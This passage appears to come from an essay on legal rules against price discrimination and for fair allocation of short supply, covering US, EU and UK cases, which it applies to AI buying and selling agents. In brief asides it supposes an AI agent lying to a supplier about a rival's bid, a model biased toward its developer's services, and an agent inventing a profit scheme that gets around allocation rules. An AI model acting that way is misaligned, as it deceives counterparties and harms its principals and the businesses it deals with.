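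Prestige wanted the trial judge to tell the jury that the harm had to be substantial. The judge's instruction instead required "a reasonable possibility" of harm to competition, and the Ninth Circuit panel agreed. In August 2026 the court declined to rehear the case with more judges. Judge Forrest, joined by Judge VanDyke, dissented in *LA International Corp. v. Prestige Brands Holdings, Inc.* (2026), arguing that the instructions had allowed a verdict based on "some" lost sales, however few.

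The figures support Forrest's argument. The jury awarded about $350,000 for nine years of discounts. Five of the wholesalers each lost an average of $2,777.78 a year, or $25,000 over the whole period. The Act triples damages, so the total passed $1 million. The trial judge also awarded the wholesalers' lawyers $3.1 million in fees, but the panel ordered the judge to recalculate that amount. Forrest expects firms to bring many more such suits over trivial differences.

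Much of the disagreement is about the word "substantially". The Act forbids price discrimination whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly", or "to injure, destroy, or prevent competition" with a firm that benefits from the discrimination. The panel read "substantially" as applying only to lessening competition, because the word "or" separates the phrases and because "substantially tend to create a monopoly" makes little sense. Forrest replied that a modifier at the head of a list normally covers the whole list. The panel's reading also makes the sentence ungrammatical, because it would have to include the phrase "may be tend to create a monopoly".

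The panel's better argument comes from the House and Senate reports of 1936, which called the previous law too restrictive because it required a victim to show general injury to competitive conditions. Congress wanted to protect the individual shop before the damage spread. This explains whose injury counts, but it doesn't establish how large the injury must be. A law could protect a single shop and still ignore a ten-dollar loss, so Forrest seems to have the stronger position on the statute's wording.

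Forrest also relied on a 2015 Second Circuit decision in which a plaintiff's claim could fail because the plaintiff had lost only a trivial number of customers to favoured buyers. Forrest thought the eye-drop jury should have considered whether the wholesalers could have sold other brands. They already sold rival drops, including some from Johnson & Johnson and Bausch & Lomb, and could have sold more of those when Clear Eyes became too expensive. Under its instructions, the jury had to treat such substitutes as irrelevant.

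This measures the damage from one product reasonably well, but it works less well for a firm that sells thousands. Losing $2,778 a year on eye drops will not close a wholesaler, but the wholesaler may close if the makers of its batteries, cough sweets and razors all give Costco a similar discount. Each maker could then truthfully say that its own contribution was small. Forrest accepts that, as Morton Salt established, a reseller need not abandon a product just because it is a small part of the business. It is less clear how a test applied to each seller separately would account for the combined effect.

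Forrest's threshold, like the prejudice requirement for losing bidders, suits a court better than a company reviewing its own agent. The company can correct a 72-cent difference promptly, without first deciding whether it is substantial.

After refusing to rehear the case, the Ninth Circuit agreed to delay its mandate, the order that puts its decision into effect, for 90 days while Prestige appeals to the Supreme Court, according to Law360's *9th Circ. OKs 90-Day Stay For Maker Of Eye Drops*. Cernak, an antitrust lawyer, suggested in *Ninth Circuit Affirms Robinson-Patman Victory But Is There Now a Circuit Split* that the Supreme Court might take an interest in the disagreement between the appeals courts.

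### Deals negotiated one at a time

Prestige made another argument, which is more relevant to AI agents than to the eye-drop case. It said that Costco's members pay a fee for Costco to "go out and secure the best price" for them. Prestige argued that this made Costco more like a buyer acting for particular customers than an ordinary shop, so Costco did not compete with the wholesalers for the same dollar.

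The argument came from Volvo Trucks v. Reeder-Simco (2006), which the Supreme Court decided in Volvo's favour. A customer described the truck it wanted and invited bids from a few dealers. A Volvo dealer that was invited to bid asked Volvo for a discount on that truck, and Volvo decided case by case. The dealer bought the truck only if it won the bid. Customers rarely invited more than one Volvo dealer, so most of a dealer's rivals sold other makes.

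Reeder-Simco, one of the dealers, complained that Volvo gave other dealers larger discounts. If Volvo gave Reeder-Simco 8% off for a bid to one haulier and another dealer 12% off for a bid to a different haulier, the second dealer would get a better price, but the two would not be competing for the same sale. The Court found that such comparisons did not show Volvo favouring one dealer over a competitor. Reeder-Simco did occasionally compete with another Volvo dealer for the same sale. By Forrest's account, Volvo twice offered the other dealer a better price for the same truck, but the Court held that this did not show that Volvo disfavoured Reeder-Simco in such contests, let alone substantially.

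The Ninth Circuit panel found the eye drops quite different from the trucks in Volvo. Costco bought Clear Eyes for its inventory and sold them to any member who came in. Its members could also shop elsewhere, and some of the wholesalers' own customers were Costco members. The wholesalers argued that Volvo would apply only if Costco's customers had first asked for bids on Clear Eyes and Costco had then asked Prestige for a discount for each bid.

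A buying agent could work in roughly the same way. If a retailer's agent receives a customer's request, asks a manufacturer's agent for a price and buys only if the customer accepts, each sale begins to resemble Volvo's truck sales. Comparators could then become scarce, even though the manufacturer is dealing with the same retailers as before. Individual negotiation alone does not have this effect. If Prestige had haggled with each wholesaler separately, it would still have been selling the same box to competing firms. Volvo was different because its dealers were usually not after the same customer.

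The Volvo decision, too, determines only when a dealer can recover damages. A manufacturer that gives one dealer 8% off and another 12%, for similar trucks in similar weeks, may have a good explanation, such as a tougher rival bid in the second sale. Or its agent may have responded to the second dealer's tone. The lack of a legal comparator is no reason not to check which explanation is right.

### When the buyer asks for too much

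Section 2(f) of the Act also makes it unlawful for a buyer to knowingly induce or receive price discrimination that the Act prohibits. This provision is the most relevant to an agent that buys for a principal, because much of that agent's job is to get better prices than the principal's competitors get.

The word "knowingly" gives the buyer considerable protection. In Automatic Canteen v. FTC (1953), a company that bought sweets for its vending machines had received prices as much as a third lower than those quoted to others. The Supreme Court held that the FTC had to show that the company knew both that its prices were lower and that the seller had no defence, such as a saving in cost. A buyer's experience of the trade can give it that knowledge. If it buys the same quantities as a rival, in the same way, and pays far less, it can work out that cost savings do not explain the difference.

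In the second important case, Great Atlantic & Pacific Tea Co. v. FTC (1979), the grocery chain A&P asked its supplier, Borden, to bid for A&P's own-label milk in the Chicago area. After getting a lower offer from another dairy, A&P told Borden that its bid was nowhere near good enough. Borden didn't know the rival's figure, but doubled the saving it offered from $410,000 to $820,000 a year. A&P accepted the new bid, knowing that it beat the rival's offer. The Supreme Court cleared A&P. Borden had a defence because it had tried in good faith to meet competition, so A&P had not induced any prohibited discrimination. The Court did not require a buyer to tell a seller that the seller's bid was already the lowest.

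A&P had not lied about the rival bid, and the Court left open whether a buyer who did lie would be liable. An appeals court had earlier held the Kroger grocery chain liable for such a lie, even though the seller had believed it and so had a defence of its own. An agent that says "your rival bid 91 cents" when the rival bid 93 is therefore not only dishonest but may also put its principal at legal risk.

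The risk is greatest when the principal resells what it buys. A cent off each carton hardly affects how many sofas the furniture maker sells. But Walmart resells the goods its AI negotiates for, and the price it pays can determine whether a smaller shop can compete. Walmart's agent can ask for a low price, show the supplier a genuine rival quote and claim the savings from its large orders. It should not demand a discount on condition that the supplier refuse the same terms to smaller shops, or keep pressing for a discount when it has good reason to think none of the listed defences would support it.

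An AI agent's knowledge may be easier to prove than a human buyer's. If the agent's records contained a competitor's price, the competitor's order sizes and a message asking the supplier to beat that price, the FTC would have much of its evidence in one place. It is uncertain how much of this knowledge a court would attribute to the principal, but it would be imprudent for a principal to rely on not having read the records.

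### Southern Glazer's and the pairs of sales

The eye-drop case compared ten wholesalers with Costco on one product. In December 2024, the FTC brought a much larger case against Southern Glazer's, the biggest distributor of wine and spirits in the United States, which had about $26 billion in sales to retailers in 2023. The FTC alleged that since at least 2018 Southern had charged independent shops far more than chains such as Total Wine, Costco and Kroger for identical bottles. The FTC put the gap at up to 67%, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Southern Glazers Wine and Spirits, LLC*.

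The comparison uses pairs of sales of the same bottle in the same period, one to a chain and the other to an independent shop nearby, sometimes only a few blocks away. These pairs apply the Act's definition of a comparator in a form that a computer can search for in sales records. They hold the product, time and local market constant so that the prices can be compared.

The two shops in a pair may cost different amounts to supply. A chain may take a full pallet at a warehouse while the independent takes three mixed cases through the front door, which may explain part of the price difference. The FTC alleged that the discounts went far beyond any such savings, and that Southern often did not tell independents about deals they could have joined. Southern denied breaking the law and asked the court to dismiss the case. The FTC answered that the company was demanding more factual detail than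 a complaint needs. The judge sided with the FTC in the *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), which let the case go ahead without deciding whether the allegations were true.

Andrew Ferguson, who voted against the suit as a commissioner and became FTC chairman in January 2025, thought Southern could show that most of the differences reflected the cost of serving different retailers. Durbin (2026), in *FTC settles with Southern Glazer's over claim it discriminated against smaller alcohol*, reports this and notes that the FTC's investigation failed to find discrimination in seven of the 33 states it had named. Ferguson raises a serious doubt about what the pairs prove. Even millions of unequal pairs would not establish unlawful discrimination if they all reflected the same difference in delivery costs. The pairs would still show where to look, and the seller would then have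 to produce its costs.

The two sides announced a settlement on 2 October 2026, without a trial or an admission of wrongdoing. Shanken News Daily's *Southern Glazer's, FTC Settlement Terms Announced* (2026) describes the proposed order, which then still needed a district judge's approval. The order would last six years and cover nearly all of Southern's sales of wine and spirits to the five largest chain retailers in 26 states. An independent monitor would oversee it, using detailed records that Southern would supply twice a year.

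The order would compare a sale to one of the chains with a sale of the same product, at about the same time, to a nearby independent that paid significantly more. A set of these pairs would count as discriminatory if the price difference exceeded a maximum based on operating costs in that state, or if it recurred and came to more than $5,000 over twelve months. Southern could then remedy this by paying the independent 1.5 times the full difference. If a shop paid $2 more than the chain down the road on each of 3,000 bottles in a year, the difference would be $6,000 and Southern would pay $9,000.

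Ferguson called the order "self-calibrating" because Southern pays only where an independent paid more than a competing chain. The independent would not have to prove that it lost customers, the issue that divided the judges in the eye-drop case. The cost-based maximum also addresses part of Ferguson's objection to the pairs, because it allows for operating costs before anyone argues about a particular shop.

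Both thresholds are compromises. A small shop that overpays by $4,000 every year may get nothing, however weak the reason for the higher price, unless the difference also exceeds the maximum for its state. But the monitor can apply the thresholds to thousands of sales without a jury, and Southern's pricing staff can check a discount against them before offering it. Southern says it does not expect to materially change its business or pricing practices. Either its prices already fall mostly within the thresholds, or it considers the payments small enough to absorb, and the monitor's records should show which.

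## Firms that others cannot avoid: MEO, Unwired Planet and platform ranking

The Robinson-Patman Act applies to small carton makers as well as large ones. European competition law has a similar rule against price discrimination but imposes it only on firms with market power, because a business can usually go elsewhere if it is treated badly. If Hale charges a packaging shop too much, the shop can buy from Dunmore or Ostrow. But if Hale is the only firm that makes the waxed cartons fish packers need, a packer that Hale's agent overcharges has to pay or stop packing fish.

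Article 102(c) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids a dominant firm from applying "dissimilar conditions to equivalent transactions" if this puts some of its trading partners at a competitive disadvantage. A firm is dominant, roughly, if it is strong enough to act without much regard for its competitors or customers. The rule protects suppliers as well as customers, so it also covers an agent that buys for a dominant retailer.

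### One rights society and two television operators

In Portugal, a cooperative called GDA is the only body that collectively manages performers' rights, including collecting their royalties. Its main customers are two competing pay-television operators, MEO and NOS. Between 2010 and 2013, GDA applied three different tariffs at the same time, and MEO's predecessor complained in 2014 that NOS was getting better terms. The Portuguese competition authority found that the tariffs did differ but dropped the case because it thought the difference had not weakened MEO's competitive position. MEO sued, and the Portuguese court asked the EU's highest court how serious the disadvantage had to be, including whether it had to reach a minimum percentage of the customer's costs and how to calculate that percentage.

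A price difference alone is not enough, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Meo v Autoridade da Concorrencia* (2018). An operator that pays more than its rival for the same service is immediately worse off, but competition between the two may be unaffected. The difference has to be capable of distorting that competition. The operator does not have to prove that it actually lost ground by a measurable amount, and the court declined to set a minimum below which discrimination doesn't count. Instead, whoever decides the case must look at all the circumstances, which can include:

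- the firm's dominant position
- the customers' power to negotiate the tariffs
- the conditions and arrangements for charging the tariffs
- how long the difference lasted
- how large it was
- whether the firm had a strategy to drive out a customer at least as efficient as its competitors

Most of these factors counted against MEO. It had some bargaining power, as one of GDA's two main customers. Portuguese law sends the parties to arbitration when they cannot agree, and GDA was charging MEO the tariff that arbitrators had set in 2012. The royalties were a fairly small part of MEO's costs, and the difference in tariffs had only a limited effect on its profits. MEO's market share grew during the period. The court also saw no motive for GDA to push MEO out, since GDA did not sell television itself. It left the final decision to the Portuguese court.

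There is a good reason not to ban every price difference, even for a monopolist. Suppose Hale sells waxed cartons to a large packer for 90 cents and to a struggling one for 70. If Hale had to charge both the same price, it might choose 90 cents and lose the struggling packer, which would leave the harbour with less competition.

Although the court refused to set a minimum, it added that if a price difference has no significant effect on the customer's costs or profits, a court may "in some circumstances" conclude that it could not have affected competition. In effect, this is a materiality threshold without a number. Wolters Kluwer's *The MEO ruling*, a commentary on the judgment, objects that it is unclear which circumstances qualify. An earlier EU judgment, Clearstream (2009), was easier on complainants. It held that a firm with a near-monopoly that charged a customer different prices for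 equivalent services for five years could not fail to put that customer at a disadvantage.

Like the thresholds in the bidding and eye-drop cases, this test suits a court better than an agent. If GDA had a pricing agent, it would know GDA's tariffs but not MEO's costs or profits, so it could not tell whether a difference in tariffs was harmless. It should probably explain or remove any difference in the tariffs competing operators are charged, without trying to predict the effect.

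### Huawei and Samsung's lower rate

A firm can also become unavoidable because an industry has agreed to rely on its inventions. A 4G phone must follow the 4G standard, which uses technology that many companies have patented. A manufacturer needs a licence for each of these standard-essential patents, so every owner could threaten to block the phone and charge far more than its invention is worth. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which helps develop the standards, therefore asks patent owners to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms.

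Unwired Planet owned several such patents and licensed its portfolio to Samsung in July 2016, shortly before a trial. It was short of cash at the time, according to Bird & Bird's *UK Supreme Court rules on FRAND approach in Unwired Planet and Conversant*. *Unwired Planet v Huawei and Huawei v Conversant*, by the patent firm Appleyard Lees, reports that Samsung's rate was much lower than the rate the trial judge, Mr Justice Birss, later found Huawei should pay. Huawei could not simply refuse a licence, because the English courts would forbid it from infringing the patents in Britain unless it took a worldwide one. It argued that Unwired Planet had to offer it Samsung's rate because Unwired Planet had promised not to discriminate.

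The lawyers argued over whether the promise was "hard-edged" or "general". The law firm Slaughter and May explains that a hard-edged promise would require the owner to give licensees in similar positions the same or similar terms, unless it had objective grounds for treating them differently. A general promise would require the owner to offer a rate based on the value of its patents, but would still allow it to give one licensee a better deal.

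In 2020, the UK Supreme Court read the promise of "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms as a single, general obligation, so "non-discriminatory" did not give a licensee a separate right to terms as good as another company's. The history of the promise supported this reading, because ETSI had considered and rejected giving every licensee a right to the most favourable terms, as the law firm Bristows notes.

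The judges also saw commercial reasons for a patent owner to charge some licensees less. The first company to take a licence may deserve a discount for bringing in early revenue and encouraging others to sign. An owner in financial trouble may have to accept a low price quickly. If every later licensee could claim the same price, the owner would be much less willing to offer it to anyone. The same applies to most agents that sell. Hale's agent, for example, would make fewer concessions if it had to extend each one to all its customers.

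A public buyer under the UK Procurement Act could not have defended the Samsung deal in this way, because Unwired Planet's need for cash was not a difference between Samsung and Huawei. The FRAND promise still protects Huawei from paying more than the patents are worth. If a fair rate is 50 cents a phone, Unwired Planet may charge Samsung 20 cents, but it may not charge Huawei 70, even if Huawei is rich or argues badly.

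In Westen's terms, Huawei has a right to a fair rate whatever Samsung pays. But somebody has to work out what the patents are worth, and the best evidence is usually what other companies have agreed to pay. Birss relied heavily on comparable licences to set Huawei's rate. An agent that had to offer "fair value" to everyone would also end up comparing deals as evidence of the right price, but it would not have to match the lowest one.

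A fair rate for Huawei also doesn't solve the problem that worried MEO. Huawei and Samsung compete to sell phones, and a large enough difference in royalties could help Samsung win customers. Birss said that even if the promise did include a right to another licensee's lower rate, that right would apply only if the difference distorted competition between the two. This is close to the test the Court of Justice adopted in MEO a year later.

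### Whether a maker of cheap phones is comparable to Apple

An American court had recently given much more weight to the comparison between licensees. TCL, a Chinese maker of mostly inexpensive phones, disputed what it should pay for Ericsson's 2G, 3G and 4G patents. After a ten-day trial in 2017, Judge James Selna found that Ericsson's two main offers were neither fair and reasonable nor free of discrimination, and he set the royalties himself. Cleary Gottlieb's *TCL v. Ericsson* (2018) describes the two methods he used. In the "top-down" method, he began with a total royalty for all the patents in a standard and gave Ericsson a share of it. In the other, he looked at what Ericsson charged firms "similarly situated" to TCL.

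Selna compared companies by where they sold, which licences they needed and whether they sold a reasonable number of phones. He disregarded their financial success, brand recognition and operating systems, and whether they had their own shops. He included Apple, Samsung, Huawei, LG, HTC and ZTE, but left out Karbonn, which sold its phones in India, and Coolpad, which sold almost entirely in China.

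Excluding Karbonn and Coolpad makes sense because patents are national. A company that sells only in India needs permission only for India, where Ericsson may have fewer patents than in the United States, so its rate is weak evidence of what a company selling worldwide should pay. Including Apple is more surprising, and the patent law blog Patently-O singled it out as an important feature of the ruling. Selna left brand out of the definition of a comparator, much as the Robinson-Patman Act leaves out size. A $100 phone and a $900 phone can use the same 4G technology, and if a famous brand could put a company in a different category, Ericsson could give Apple a lower percentage rate without having to justify it to TCL.

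Comparable companies could still get different licences. Ericsson did not have to offer TCL its non-essential patents just because it had licensed them to others, according to the Essential Patent Blog (2018). As with the eye-drop coupon, the headline price did not cover everything each company gave Ericsson. Some had paid lump sums and others had licensed their own patents to Ericsson in return, so the experts had to convert each deal into an effective rate before comparing them.

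Selna also objected to minimum royalties, which, like Morton Salt's quantity discounts, can discriminate even when the same formula applies to everyone. If every manufacturer pays 1% of a phone's price but at least $2, a company selling $900 phones pays $9 per phone, or 1%, while a company selling $100 phones pays $2, or 2%.

In 2019, the Federal Circuit vacated the judgment because Ericsson had a constitutional right to have a jury decide what TCL owed for its past sales. TCL asked the Supreme Court to take the case, Ericsson opposed the request in its *Brief in Opposition* (2020), and the Court declined. Selna's choice of comparators is therefore not binding, but the Federal Circuit did not rule on whether he had chosen well.

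### When a platform competes with the businesses it ranks

GDA had little reason to harm MEO because it did not run a television service. Google, by contrast, ranks hotel and flight websites in its search results while offering hotel and flight searches of its own. Favouring one's own products or services is called self-preferencing, and the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) restricts it for the largest platforms, known as gatekeepers.

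The European Commission, which enforces the DMA, presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it is large enough financially and runs a listed type of service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. By April 2026, it had given seven companies this status for 23 services, according to its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). The Commission justifies the extra duties by pointing out that gatekeepers can shape the conditions under which other businesses reach customers. The owner of a hotel website who dislikes its Google ranking cannot easily find the same customers elsewhere.

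Under Article 6(5), a gatekeeper must not treat its own services "more favourably, in ranking and related indexing and crawling" than similar services from other companies. It must also apply transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to the ranking. Unlike Article 102(c), the rule does not require proof that the ranking could distort competition. It also lists no acceptable reasons for favouring the gatekeeper's own service, whereas the Robinson-Patman Act lists such reasons for price differences.

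On 23 July 2026, the Commission fined Google €460 million for breaking this rule and another €430 million for restricting how app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. Google had shown its own services at the top of the page or with richer images and filters, without giving similar services from other firms the same prominence, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). Google had 60 days to comply or risk further penalties.

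The full decision covers nine services, including shopping, flights, hotels, translation, sports results and games (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*). For each, the Commission asked whether Google offered something distinct from ordinary search, whether other companies had similar services in the results, and whether Google treated its own service better.

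Whether a feature counts as a distinct service matters because a feature that is simply part of search has no rival to compare it with. The Commission decided that a box of hotel offers becomes a separate service once users can filter and compare the offers there in order to book. A solitaire game that users can play on the results page is also separate, because playing it has nothing to do with searching the web. The Commission also considered where the content came from. Google's sports results relied mostly on data licensed from selected companies, whereas a search engine in principle searches all websites.

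The same reasoning could apply to an AI agent that looks for carton suppliers. If it searches the whole market, its list is a search result. If it chooses from a pool of firms that have signed contracts with its developer, it is offering something closer to a marketplace, and the developer has an interest in which firm gets the order.

Google changed its European search results on 8 September 2026. Rival services such as Expedia and Booking.com can now appear before Google's own (Mehta, 2026, *Google Search is being forced to change*). Google warned that the changes would make its results worse, but all the figures behind the warning came from Google (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google made EU search worse, and announced it*). If Google is right, its users get worse results so that other businesses are treated fairly. But the ban is on special treatment, so Google's hotel search can still come first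 if it is better on criteria applied equally to everyone.

### Whether the ranking rule reaches AI assistants

The European Commission says in its *DMA Review* that it is already applying the relevant duties to AI services, and that they cover AI that forms an integral part of a designated service. Google Search is a designated service, so the duties should cover AI Overviews (the AI-written answers above the search results) and AI Mode (the conversational version of search). The July decision did not find that either broke the rule. Google has proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to both, and the Commission said in July that it was still discussing these proposals.

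The DMA covers a separate assistant, such as ChatGPT, only if the Commission designates it. The DMA's list of services includes "virtual assistants", but none of the 23 services designated by April 2026 was one. The Commission's review left the list unchanged, without adding generative AI, but the Commission said it would consider whether some AI services count as virtual assistants.

Under the DMA, a virtual assistant handles requests and, on that basis, gives access to other services or controls devices. Some commentators doubt that chatbots fit this definition. *Regulating artificial intelligence*, by the law firm Hausfeld, summarises the argument that a chatbot mainly answers questions itself. This is reasonable for a chatbot that explains how cartons are made. It is much less convincing for an agent that contacts Dunmore, Hale and Ostrow and places an order, because giving access to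 other services is most of what that agent does.

If the Commission did designate such an agent, the ranking rule would suit it fairly well. The DMA's definition of ranking includes the prominence that virtual assistants give to goods and services, even when they present only one result, so a developer could not avoid the rule by having its agent recommend a single supplier. This matters because researchers have begun to measure whether models favour their own developers' services.

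The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, but under the Digital Services Act rather than the Digital Markets Act (DMA). ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, and it must now undergo risk assessments and independent audits (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Those duties do not include the DMA's ban on self-preferencing. The designation may still make a later one under the DMA easier, since both laws define a search engine as a service that can, in principle, search all websites.

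Even then, the rule would mainly protect businesses that compete with the assistant's owner. OpenAI does not make cartons, so its assistant would not be self-preferencing if it favoured Dunmore over Hale for no good reason. Hale would have to rely on the second part of Article 6(5), which requires fair and non-discriminatory conditions for ranking. It is less clear how far that requirement covers the treatment of two outside firms.

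Article 102(c) might not help Hale either. Suppose 200 small furniture makers all buy through agents built on the same model, which is slightly biased against Hale. Hale could survive losing any one of these customers, but not all of them. None of the furniture makers is dominant. The model's developer may be, but it doesn't buy cartons or trade with Hale. Hale then depends on the model about as much as MEO depended on GDA, but it has no dominant trading partner to complain about.

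## Dividing short supply among customers: the US commercial code and Roth Steel v. Sharon Steel

A shortage can make customers dependent on an ordinary supplier, at least for a few months. Suppose a fire at a paper mill leaves Hale with only 300 pallets of cartons for October. Hale has contracts to supply 600: 100 to a tea merchant, 200 to a bakery and 300 to a brewery. Other carton makers are short too. An agent running a tender usually has to pick one winner, but Hale's agent can give every customer some cartons, so it needs a way to decide how many each gets.

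### What the commercial code requires

The Uniform Commercial Code is a model law on commerce that American states enact with small variations. Section 2-615 covers sellers who cannot deliver everything they promised. The New York State Senate's *Excuse by Failure of Presupposed Conditions* gives the traditional wording, and the Iowa Legislature publishes the same rule with "the seller" in place of "he".

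Under paragraph (a), a seller does not break its contract by delivering late, or not at all, if an event has made delivery impracticable and the contract rested on the assumption that no such event would happen. Paragraph (b) applies when the event removes only part of the seller's capacity. The seller must then divide what it has among its customers, and may do so "in any manner which is fair and reasonable". Paragraph (c) requires the seller to warn each buyer in good time and estimate that buyer's share.

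The seller is excused only if it complies with (b) and (c). If Hale divides its cartons unfairly, it owes damages for the pallets it failed to deliver, despite the fire.

Paragraph (b) partly settles who the comparators are. The seller must include customers with contracts in the division, and may also include regular customers who have no contract at the time and its own needs for further manufacture. If Hale fills some of its cartons with packing kits it makes itself, it may keep some cartons back for the kits. The paragraph is much vaguer about the shares, since "fair and reasonable" could describe many different divisions.

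### Steel for a subsidiary

Roth Steel and Toledo Steel Tube, sister companies that made steel tubing, bought sheet steel from Sharon Steel, a producer with about 1% of American output. In November 1972, when the industry was running at roughly 70% of capacity, Sharon agreed to supply them at a discount throughout 1973. Then federal price controls discouraged imports and encouraged exports, demand rose, and the mills could not keep up. Celebrezze (1983) recounts what followed in *Roth Steel Products v. Sharon Steel Corporation*, his opinion for the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio.

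Sharon began "blanking" certain months, refusing new orders for those months and using all the steel it made in them to fill overdue ones. It blanked October and December 1973, turning away Roth's orders for 700 tons in October and Toledo's order for 425 tons in December. Clearing the backlog first was less even-handed than it sounds, because the two companies' contract dated from November 1972, before the flood of orders that Sharon accepted in the first half of 1973. A queue based on the date of the promise would have put them near the front.

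Sharon had taken those later orders knowing that raw materials were short. Celebrezze concluded that overbooking, rather than the shortage itself, had caused Sharon's failure to deliver in 1973, so the company had no excuse for it.

In 1974 the two companies bought order by order, at Sharon's price on the day of shipment. Deliveries came three to five months late, and because prices kept rising, each delay made the steel more expensive. Roth and Toledo accepted this partly because they had no other supplier, and partly because Sharon assured them that it had to share its limited output equitably. In May they learned that Sharon was selling about 20,000 tons a month, 15% of its production, to its subsidiary, Ohio Metal Processing. The subsidiary operated as a warehouse and resold the steel at premium prices, which brought in more than the price controls otherwise allowed.

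The court rejected Sharon's excuse for 1974 on a narrow ground. Sharon had started allocating steel in the autumn of 1973, and nothing in the record showed that Ohio Metal Processing was a contract customer or a regular customer then. Sharon "activated" it as a warehouse only in February or March 1974. Since section 2-615(b) limits allocation to those two kinds of customer, a system that included anyone else was unreasonable. The allowance for further manufacture would hardly have helped, because a warehouse that resells steel does not manufacture anything.

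Every delay of more than 90 days was therefore a breach, and the buyers had accepted shorter delays as normal. The court did not settle the damages for the late steel, because the trial judge had to decide whether the two buyers had waited too long to give notice of a breach. They gave it nearly five months after discovering the sales.

Celebrezze reached this result without examining how much steel each customer got. An agent could apply a formula perfectly to every customer on its list and still fail if its principal had put an affiliate there. An agent might also come up with the warehouse arrangement unprompted, and probably would have if told to earn as much as possible from scarce steel within the price controls.

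The case also shows how a court treats reasons offered after the fact. In 1973 Sharon had threatened to stop selling to the two companies unless they paid more. At trial it argued that a clause in its November letter entitled it to raise prices. The court accepted that rising costs would have led an ordinary merchant to ask for a new price, but found no evidence that anyone at Sharon had relied on the clause at the time. It held that Sharon had acted in bad faith and that the price increase was ineffective. An agent that records its reasons when it divides the goods would at least have evidence of what they were.

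### A division that a court upheld

Giving goods to a subsidiary is not always unfair. *Terry v. Atlantic Richfield Co*, a 1977 California appeals court decision, upheld the plan Atlantic Richfield (ARCO) used during the gasoline shortage of 1973. ARCO gave every dealer, including stations run by its subsidiaries, the same percentage of what that dealer had bought in the same month of 1972. The percentage was 84% in late May, 96% in June and 100% from July to September.

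The plaintiffs had opened their station in December 1971 and sold little at first, partly because their storage tanks leaked. They sold about 60,000 gallons in the second quarter of 1972, but 50,000 in May 1973 alone. If June 1972 was an average month for that quarter, their allotment for June 1973 was about 19,000 gallons. They used up their allotment in the first week of each month, but they also stayed open 24 hours a day and did not limit sales, while other stations cut their hours and limited how much customers could buy.

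Friedman described fairness here as a "collective quality" of how a supplier treats its customers as a group. The plaintiffs could not defeat the plan by showing that another formula would have given them more. ARCO used a full year as its base period to allow for the seasons. March and April 1973 would have been misleading because customers with large storage tanks had already begun to order extra. ARCO turned down the plaintiffs under the plan's hardship procedure after finding that the work on their tanks had ended in May 1972 and had not affected their June sales.

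This is weaker support for ARCO's formula than it looks, because the plaintiffs conceded that the plan was fair in general and complained only about its effect on them. And after the federal government took over the allocation in January 1974, it increased their share.

### Three ways to divide 300 pallets

ARCO divided its gasoline in proportion to past purchases. Hale's agent could divide Hale's supply in proportion to its customers' contracts, but it has at least two other serious options.

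| Customer | Ordered | Proportional shares | Equal awards | Equal losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea merchant | 100 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Bakery | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Brewery | 300 | 150 | 100 | 200 |

Under the proportional rule, each customer gets the same percentage of its order. Hale has 300 pallets against orders for 600, so each customer gets 50 percent. Under equal awards, each customer gets the same number of pallets, but never more than it ordered. Under equal losses, each customer goes short by the same number. Hale is 300 pallets short, so each customer loses 100, which leaves the tea merchant with none. If a customer had ordered fewer than 100, it would get none and the others would absorb the rest of the loss.

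All three rules give customers with the same order the same share, because each rule applies a single figure to everyone (the percentage, the maximum award or the loss) and a customer's share depends only on that figure and the size of its order. If the tea merchant had ordered 200 pallets, like the bakery, the two would get about 86 each under the proportional rule, 100 each under equal awards and 67 each under equal losses.

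So the requirement to treat equal claims equally does not determine which of the three rules to use. Even giving everyone nothing would satisfy it. This is a numerical example of Westen's complaint about the formula. The brewery's share can be 100, 150 or 200 pallets, depending on the rule. An agent free to pick a new rule every month could favour the brewery for years, and each division of the supply would pass a test that checked only for equal treatment of equal orders.

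The choice of rule has to rest on something else, such as what the customers were promised. Under the official comment on section 2-615, as Friedman quotes it, sellers in doubt should favour contract customers, with "supplies prorated evenly among them regardless of price". That supports the proportional rule, which fills the same share of every contract. It also means Hale's agent should not send the cartons to whoever would pay the most. Equal awards are better for small customers, and might be the right choice if the tea merchant would close without its full order while the brewery could switch to crates. Equal losses seem hardest to defend here, since a customer with a valid contract gets nothing.

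The rules also differ in how easily customers can exploit them. Suppose the brewery expects a shortage and orders 600 pallets instead of 300. Under the proportional rule, its share rises from 150 to 200. Under equal losses, it gets all 300, so the bakery now gets nothing too. Under equal awards, it gains nothing by exaggerating, but it could split its original order among three subsidiaries that each ask for 100. Each of the five customers would then get 60 pallets, giving the brewery's companies 180 instead of 100. Splitting makes no difference under the proportional rule.

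Proportional shares work well if the agent bases them on something customers could not inflate once they saw the shortage coming, as ARCO did when it used its 1972 sales. However, an old base period penalises firms that have grown since. A hardship procedure can correct some of this, but it gives the agent more room for favouritism, so the conditions for using it should be as definite as the formula for the shares.

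### Things that do not divide

Some things can't be divided among customers. If Hale has only one free slot on its printing press before Christmas and all three customers want it, Hale has to use a queue, a rotation or a lottery. It could also draw lots for the 300 pallets, but there would be little point in leaving two businesses with no cartons when it could give some to each.

First come, first served is easy to understand and check, and the agent does not have to judge anybody's needs. But it favors whoever hears of the slot first or has staff free to answer at once. An agent can also apply it without announcing it, by dealing with the first reply to arrive. The rule must also define what counts as joining the queue, because Roth and Toledo were early by contract date but late by order date.

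If three customers take turns, none of them misses more than two slots in a row, and anyone can check the record to see whose turn is next. Rotation works poorly for something that comes up only once, and someone still has to go first. It also treats all customers as having an equal claim unless the agent gives some of them more turns.

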